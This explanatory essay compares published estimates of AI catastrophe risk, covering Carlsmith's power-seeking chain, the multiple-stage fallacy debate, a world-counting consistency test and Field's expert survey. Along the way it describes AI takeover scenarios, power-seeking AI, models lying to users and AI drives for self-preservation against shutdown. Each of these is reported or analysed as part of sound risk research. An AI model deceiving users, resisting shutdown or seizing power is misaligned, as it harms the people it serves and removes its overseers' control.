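Dalrymple, known online as davidad, describes the estimate differently in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, where he and Vals discuss it without mentioning that condition. He says the "default trajectory" of AI development, which includes AI systems improving themselves and their successors, probably leads to systems that could bring the most dangerous period to an acceptable end. He expects the systems' behavior to improve along the way and doesn't think the models of 2026 are good enough to do this yet. He also calls a risk of 5–8% unacceptable and wants more work to reduce it.

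These descriptions are consistent if "no further progress" means that human researchers develop no new methods and AI does the remaining work, but not if it means that alignment makes no progress at all. Dalrymple's words support the first reading, on which the estimate depends on a great deal of future progress that he expects to happen almost automatically.

His reason is that models have learned from human writing what it means to be good, and that reflecting on their own behavior brings them closer to it. He says that in 2024 and 2025, models trained mostly on AI feedback based on written principles turned out better than models trained mostly to pass automatic tests. In *Dialogue*, Gabriel Alfour objects that models still regularly lie to users, and that people who talk to them for thousands of hours adapt to them without noticing. Dalrymple concedes that models often deceive users.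 He also says that existing benchmarks don't measure goodness well and that he regained his confidence by talking to the models. Other people can't easily check that evidence, so it is a weak basis for their own estimates.

Dalrymple and Greenblatt would also revise their estimates in opposite directions if governments slowed AI down. Greenblatt's safest plan takes ten years. Dalrymple thinks a pause would have been wise in 2023 but had become exceptionally dangerous by 2026, because freely available models were close to being able to help with serious cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the world needed aligned superintelligence to defend itself. So "a major effort to make AI safe" can't serve as a common condition for their estimates unless it's clear whether the effort includes slowing down.

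His estimate later fell again. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast episode, puts his p(doom) at under 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022. (The AI model Fable 5 wrote the introduction containing these figures and disclosed a conflict of interest, since Dalrymple thinks well of it.) He may have become more hopeful, but his estimate could also have fallen because it stopped assuming no further progress. Suppose he put the risk at 6.5% without further progress, and saw an 80% chance of progress that would halve it. His overall estimate would then be 0.20 × 6.5% + 0.80 × 3.25%, or 3.9%, without any change of mind.

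The low number also excludes the gradual disempowerment of biological humans, which many people would call doom. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple considers it "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad.

### Six premises and a date

Froolow's race began from the best-known chain of conditional steps, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built from six claims about the world by 2070:

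1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
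4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's total was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The total is the product of six probabilities, so it can double without a big change in any of them. If all six were equal, each would have to be about 61% to give a total of 5%, and about 68% to give 10%. Few people could say with confidence which of those two numbers better described their view of any of the claims.

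The total is an unconditional probability, even though each step is conditional. It accounts for the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and for whatever people do to prevent trouble. It excludes catastrophes after 2070 and those that don't involve AI seeking power, such as one caused by a dictator using obedient AI.

The first claim is about what AI can do, so news about capabilities alone can raise the final risk estimate. If a forecaster raises the probability of that claim from 50% to 100% and leaves the other five probabilities unchanged, the risk estimate should double, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about alignment.

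### How a 30% chance of failure becomes 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar chain to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chain lists five things that could save humanity, and doom requires all of them to fail. Doom here means that misaligned AI kills everyone or permanently takes power away from people, at any time up to the very distant future.

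| What could save humanity, if nothing above it has | Chance that it does | Chance that humanity is still in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch a dangerous AI in time, shut it down and ban the technology | 60% | 3.2% |
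| Even a superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The blogger thinks there is a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make superintelligence safe, and that better methods would work in 70% of those cases. If somebody builds superintelligence, the chance that alignment fails is therefore 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. The other three steps reduce this to 2.6%. On these estimates, the chance of success is 70% if success means that ordinary training is enough, 91% if it means that alignment works by some method, and 97.4% if it means that misaligned AI never defeats humanity.

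The blogger puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, including misuse, at about 8%. If the two figures don't overlap, the total is about 11%, four times the number people quote.

### The objection to multiplied steps

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this kind of reasoning can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky had named it the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years earlier and described three ways it goes wrong. People don't revise their estimates enough when they assume that earlier steps have been passed. They forget there may be other routes to the same result. They also tend to give each step a moderate probability, and multiplying enough of these together brings any estimate close to zero.

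The blogger had anticipated this. Each of the five numbers is explicitly conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. People can also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when an argument does need several things to be true. The blogger contrasts the chain with the forecaster Nate Silver's chain about Donald Trump, in which a candidate who had passed the first few stages was very likely to pass the rest. This did not seem true of AI, because better methods could still work after ordinary training had failed.

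Harms answers that calling a number conditional is easier than making it conditional. The blogger trusts better methods partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and train it in many different situations. But by that point in the chain, ordinary training of this kind has already failed.

The error can be large. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of being easy and a 40% chance of being hard. Suppose also that ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working if it is easy and a 32.5% chance if it is hard. Each then starts with a 70% chance of working, as in the blogger's chain. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is 90% likely to be hard, and the chance that better methods work falls to 39%. Using 39% instead of 70% for that step, with the other steps unchanged, raises the chance of doom from 2.6% to 5.3%.

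Harms also shows that the same technique can produce alarming numbers. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of a hundred years, the chance that everyone dies within the century is 63%. The fourth step in the blogger's chain can also be split. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of these five has an 80% chance, all five happen about 33% of the time, compared with the blogger's 60%. That change alone would raise the chance of doom to 4.4%.

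Recombining steps is a useful check, because splitting a step shouldn't change the answer if every number is right. Harms points out that ordinary training and better methods, each given a 70% chance of success, could form a single step with a 91% chance. The two 70% chances sound cautious, but it sounds bold to be 91% confident that researchers will align superintelligence in time and that every developer who matters will use their methods. Anyone who accepts the first description but not the second should change at least one of the numbers. Harms would keep only two steps, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. The blogger's figures then become 90% and about 97%. Harms thinks anyone who gives doom less than 5% once superintelligence exists is either overconfident or uninformed.

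The objection is a good reason to distrust the 2.6%, but it doesn't provide a better number, and correcting one step at a time has only about doubled it. Harms objects more to what the estimate assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, that everyone dies *if* somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they hope that people won't. A ban therefore wouldn't be evidence against the book's thesis, although it does lower the blogger's total.

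The blogger's numbers give 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 7.2%, leaving out the chances that nobody builds superintelligence or that people shut it down. That figure allows for breakthroughs in alignment. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky, who avoids giving such figures, would say about 99% for a strong superintelligence built without such breakthroughs. Removing the blogger's step for better methods to match that condition gives 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%, which closes some of the gap but leaves most of it.

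Forecasters can also change their totals a great deal by changing how they adjust the result after multiplying a chain of probabilities. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (August 2026), Robins got 42.22% from a chain of 11 claims, then reduced it to an all-things-considered 17.42% because a forecaster's own argument might be wrong. The previous figure was 3.38%. Robins had become more pessimistic about some of the claims, but most of the increase came from discounting the chain less heavily. Robins had concluded that the old discounting method was a mistake that understated the risk by more than a factor of ten.

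## Telling a difference of definition from a real disagreement

Robins' estimate rose about fivefold mostly because of a change in method, and readers know this only because Robins explained it. Most people who publish an estimate explain much less, so when two people give different numbers, readers have to work out whether the two disagree about AI or answered different questions. One way is to ask whether one person could give both numbers without contradicting themselves.

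### One forecaster and a hundred worlds

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely ways the future could go. Somebody builds superintelligence in all of them.

| What happens | Worlds | Worlds where everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a full solution in time, every developer uses it, and the future is good | 10 | 0 |
| Researchers find the same solution in time, but a small group seizes power permanently | 5 | 0 |
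| Nobody finds a full solution, but AI obeys people anyway and the future is good | 30 | 0 |
| Nobody finds a full solution, AI obeys people anyway, and people ruin the future | 15 | 0 |
| The leading laboratory's AI obeys, but another developer's AI takes over | 15 | 5 |
| The leading laboratory's own AI takes over | 25 | 10 |

In the 45 worlds where AI obeys without a full solution, developers got by with imperfect methods, close supervision and luck. They have nothing they could rely on for the next system. Counting worlds gives this forecaster's answer to each version of the question:

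| Success condition | Worlds that count | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a full solution in time | 10 + 5 | 15% |
| The future is good | 10 + 30 | 40% |
| No AI takeover happens | 10 + 5 + 30 + 15 | 60% |
| The leading laboratory's AI obeys | 10 + 5 + 30 + 15 + 15 | 75% |
| Humanity survives | 100 − 5 − 10 | 85% |

The 15% is especially easy to misread because this forecaster also puts the chance of extinction at 15%, but the two sets of 15 worlds do not overlap.

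The table also shows that, for this forecaster, a full solution nearly doubles the chance of a good future, from 35% (30 of the 85 worlds without one) to 67% (10 of the 15 worlds with one). Even so, three-quarters of the good futures (30 of the 40) happen without a full solution.

Forecasters can also report the same number and still disagree. A second, more pessimistic forecaster might expect an AI takeover in 60 of the 100 worlds and report a 40% chance that alignment succeeds, meaning no takeover. The first forecaster could also report 40%, meaning a good future. They would seem to agree until someone asked both for the chance of a takeover, which the first puts at 40% and the second at 60%.

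### How to test two estimates

Two estimates conflict if no single set of beliefs could produce both. A reader can test a pair by writing down what event each estimate is about, its time horizon, whose AI it covers and what it assumes, then trying to fill in one table of possible worlds and their probabilities that gives both numbers. The estimates are compatible if any such table exists, and otherwise the two people believe different things.

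The clearest sign that two estimates conflict is that, under the same deadline and assumptions, a narrower disaster is given a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. For example, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 is incompatible with a 10% chance that it kills at least a tenth of humanity by then. The conflict is even greater if the 10% estimate has a later deadline.

Two estimates also conflict if they cover outcomes that can't both happen and their probabilities add up to more than 100%. For example, someone who gives a 70% chance of a good future disagrees with someone who gives a 40% chance of AI takeover, provided both count every takeover as bad.

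A conditional estimate and an all-things-considered one are sometimes compatible only if the person who gave the second holds an odd belief. A 60% chance of takeover if somebody builds superintelligence is consistent with a 6% chance overall only if superintelligence is at most 10% likely. If the person who gave the 6% estimate thinks superintelligence is 80% likely, the two forecasters disagree about how likely takeover would be if somebody built it.

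Some estimates seem to conflict only because their questions define the event differently. The LessWrong post *probability of ai caused disaster* compares questions on forecasting sites, where people gave a higher probability to a disaster that kills a million people than to one that kills 100,000. The two answers don't conflict, because the question about a million deaths covered more events. It also counted economic damage of $100 billion and included disasters caused by people misusing AI. On another question, forecasters gave an even higher probability, 44%, to a disaster costing $1 trillion, because that question allowed until 2070 for it to happen.

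### Estimates that fit together

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, sets Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade beside the "maybe 20%" for misaligned AI putting an end to normal life within a year. (Wennerberg attributes the newer figure to Buck Shlegeris, although Wilkins had attributed nearly the same words to Paul Christiano. The test comes out the same whoever wrote it.)

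One person could easily believe both the newer estimate of 20% in one year and Hubinger's 10% in ten, because the newer estimate covers a wider range of outcomes over a shorter period. Suppose that in 2 worlds out of 100 everyone dies within the year, in 18 humanity survives a war or some other upheaval within the year, and in another 10 everyone dies later in the decade. The chance of upheaval or worse within a year is then 20%, and the chance of extinction within a decade is 12%. The newer estimate could therefore be higher or lower than Hubinger's without conflicting with it.

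Wennerberg complains that Hubinger announced possible extinction as if it were a fun fact, and that "dry qualifiers" bury the danger in the newer estimate. This is a fair complaint about how to warn the public, but readers need the qualifiers to tell whether the two estimates conflict.

Two of Geoffrey Hinton's estimates seem to contradict each other. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him in April 2024 as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The second estimate has no deadline and may cover more than extinction. Someone could consistently assign 10% to extinction within 20 years, 20% to later extinction, and 25% to permanent rule by AI over living people, for a total of 55%. But if Hinton meant extinction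 within 20 years both times, the estimates conflict. He may also have chosen the 10% as suitable advice for officials rather than as an exact report of his own belief.

### If anyone builds it

Hubinger's estimate does conflict with the Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts. Harford reports that the AI models' forecasts were less than 5% for AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050, and 8.5% for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids. Hubinger gives a higher probability to a far worse disaster in a shorter time. The models' forecasts change from week to week, but even the 6% that the institute published for 2050 is too low to be consistent with his estimate.

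The best-known claim about extinction is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's (2025) book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die, and they say this isn't hyperbole. They expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to develop goals that bring it into conflict with people, and they think people would lose badly.

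The claim is conditional, as Harms stressed, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can still prevent anyone from building such an AI. Lawfare also describes the book as being about what would happen if engineers succeeded. Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, make the same conditional claim in slightly weaker words, calling extinction "the expected outcome". Neither version gives the chance that everyone will die, which also depends on whether people stop in time.

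The book's claim therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with low estimates of overall risk. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid progress by 2030. A person who accepts that estimate, but also gives a 99% chance of extinction if the book's condition is met, must think that after such progress there is at most about a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods early enough to kill everyone by 2100. That chance seems too low if AI already matches or surpasses the best humans in 2030. But some of the panel's forecasters expected alarming events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe that large, and researchers might also find much better methods. Without the panel's probability for superintelligence, nobody can be sure that the panel disagrees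 with the book.

The philosophy blogger whose chain of steps ended at 2.6% clearly disagrees with the book. Under the book's own condition, the blogger's numbers give a 24% chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from them. That event includes everything the book predicts, plus takeovers that people survive. The two estimates can't both be right, because everyone can't be dead in 99 of 100 worlds if everyone is dead or powerless in only 24.

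They disagree mainly about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use birth control. The blogger replies that evolution never tried to prevent birth control, whereas developers can train an AI in many situations and penalize the behavior they fear most. Experiments on weaker models can provide some evidence, but both sides can dispute whether the results will hold for superintelligence.

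Other critics reject a different step in the argument. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks that writers on AI risk say too little about how it would kill everyone. Kaveh compares their reasoning to chess, where a better player wins even if nobody can predict the moves. In the physical world, Kaveh argues, an AI would have to move huge amounts of material and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Someone could agree with the book about an AI's goals and with Kaveh about logistics, and expect a takeover that leaves most people alive.

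### What else people disagree about

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who work on AI to look for causes of disagreement other than definitions. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, along with some doctoral students, personal contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% (111 people) responded.

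Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field had based the statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. In the survey, AGI meant AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement with six of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

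| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
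| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups nearly agree that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ widely on whether people could turn it off. So they may disagree more about whether people can control AI than about what AI will try to do. This is weak evidence, though, because every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

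Field describes two broad outlooks. Some people see AI as a tool that its users can control. Others expect it to become an agent that they can't. People with the first outlook tended to know less about AI safety. Overall, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Another 21% knew it fairly well or well. (Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a slip.)

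Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from rejecting them, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. People may also know the idea without knowing the term. Most respondents didn't know the term, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means.

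The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than they are. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well, and they may have read about it because they were already worried.

Field also ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had caused it. Only 87 people completed the second rating, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate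 effect. Five minutes of reading is also too little to give someone real knowledge of a field.

People's views on when AGI should be built were linked to whether they believed AI could be turned off. Those who thought AGI should come soon rated the statement about turning AI off 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI rated it 1.8. People who believe AI can be turned off have less reason to delay AGI, but wanting AGI soon may also make that belief easier to hold.

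The survey can't directly explain disagreements over p(doom), because Field didn't ask for probabilities. Field also didn't define "catastrophic risks". When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent named the idea that AI will destroy humanity, and another named the idea that the danger comes from rogue AI instead of slow harm to society. Agreement with the survey's statements is also hard to interpret. 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Those views are compatible, because people can exaggerate a danger that is still worth worrying about.

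Events can settle some of these disagreements. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. AI has since improved faster than most people expected. The main exception Todd found was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Experts who dismissed the danger because they thought AGI was far away should now worry more, but they can't infer from this progress how hard alignment will be.

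### Whether the numbers are too loose

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. People make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. Harford retells how a court astrologer survived Louis XI of France's plan to execute him. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, he saved himself by answering that he would die three days before the king.

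The test works only on numbers that people sincerely believe. The astrologer made his prediction to stay alive, so it wasn't evidence of what he believed. Hinton has said that he gave his 10% figure to convey seriousness and not as a prediction, so we may learn very little from finding that it conflicts with another number.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that wide variation in the numbers is unsurprising because there is no agreed method and no data. But some of the spread in Shendruk's own table comes from listing different kinds of statements together. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears with ">0%", which is compatible with every other number in the table, including more than 95% for Yudkowsky. The article also moves Hubinger's deadline forward to 2030.

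Rough estimates can still be compared roughly. Christiano's estimate drifts between 33% and 66% from day to day, which in odds is a range from about 1:2 to 2:1, a factor of four. A gap smaller than that might reflect only a change of mood. The book's claim, taken as 99%, gives odds of 99:1, while the blogger's 24% gives odds of about 1:3. These differ by a factor of about 300, which is far too large for imprecision to explain.

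The disagreement between Hubinger and the AI models is probably larger than it first appears. The odds for Hubinger's 10% are only about twice those for the models' 5%, but Hubinger's figure is for extinction and the models' is for the death of a tenth of humanity. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for that wider disaster. If the same ratio held here, the models' figure for extinction would be about 1.25%, and the odds would differ by a factor of about nine. The models' figure also covers an extra 14 years, so the gap for the same event and period is probably larger still.

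Question wording can also produce a small gap between estimates, as it probably did in the AI Impacts survey, so the test is much more convincing when the gap is large.

Gold wants people to stop publishing these numbers but accepts that they can be useful for comparing beliefs. The test requires only that, because an estimate that predicts the future poorly can still show that its author disagrees with someone.

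Harford's best example supports careful definitions. Planners at a large mainframe maker forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. They forecast the wrong event, because they could have predicted demand perfectly and still not known that customers would want laptops and games consoles. Likewise, somebody who knows only that humanity has an 85% chance of surviving can't tell whether the most urgent danger is a careless competitor, the leading laboratory's own AI or a dictator.

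In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) objects on political grounds that putting numbers on the future turns a public choice into a technical one. Recht argues that this shuts out people without the approved expertise and lets opponents with different values argue about forecasts forever. Recht is right that comparing estimates can't decide what a society should do. But people don't need to know how AI works to ask whether "success" includes a world ruled by a few dozen people, and asking this brings the value judgment back into public debate, where Recht wants it.

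### Disputes that definitions can hide

People who have seen how much definitions matter can start to blame them for every disagreement. They may be tempted to tell two opponents that they are only using different definitions, especially to avoid a long argument about human extinction.

There is good evidence that definitions explain only part of the spread. Shendruk shows that when participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, the answers within nearly every group ran from 0% to about 75%, even though everyone was given the same event and deadline. Some participants may have misread the question or answered carelessly, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large range. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration also still disagreed widely, although they understood each other's arguments.

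Sometimes people use different definitions and also disagree. A commenter under *summary of posts on xpt forecasts on ai risk and timelines* compared the tournament's superforecasters with Samotsvety, another team of forecasters. The commenter thought the two sets of questions were hard to compare directly, but that the gap was large enough to suggest the groups would still disagree substantially if they answered the same question. Someone would have to ask both groups that question to find out how much they disagree.

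The test can also miss real disagreements, because a reader can reconcile almost any two estimates by inventing strange beliefs. A table of worlds that gives both numbers proves only that somebody could hold both views. We can check by asking the people who made the estimates whether they believe the table. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction overall could accept the book's claim if they thought superintelligence was very unlikely. But if they expect superintelligence within ten years and think it will probably be safe, they really do disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares.

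Busy people seldom answer so many follow-up questions, but AI models might. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas an AI model could quickly give separate probabilities for a full solution, a takeover, extinction and a good future, both with and without superintelligence. But Alexander says researchers still need to test, among other things, how AI forecasters handle conditional questions, and comparing estimates like these depends heavily on such questions.
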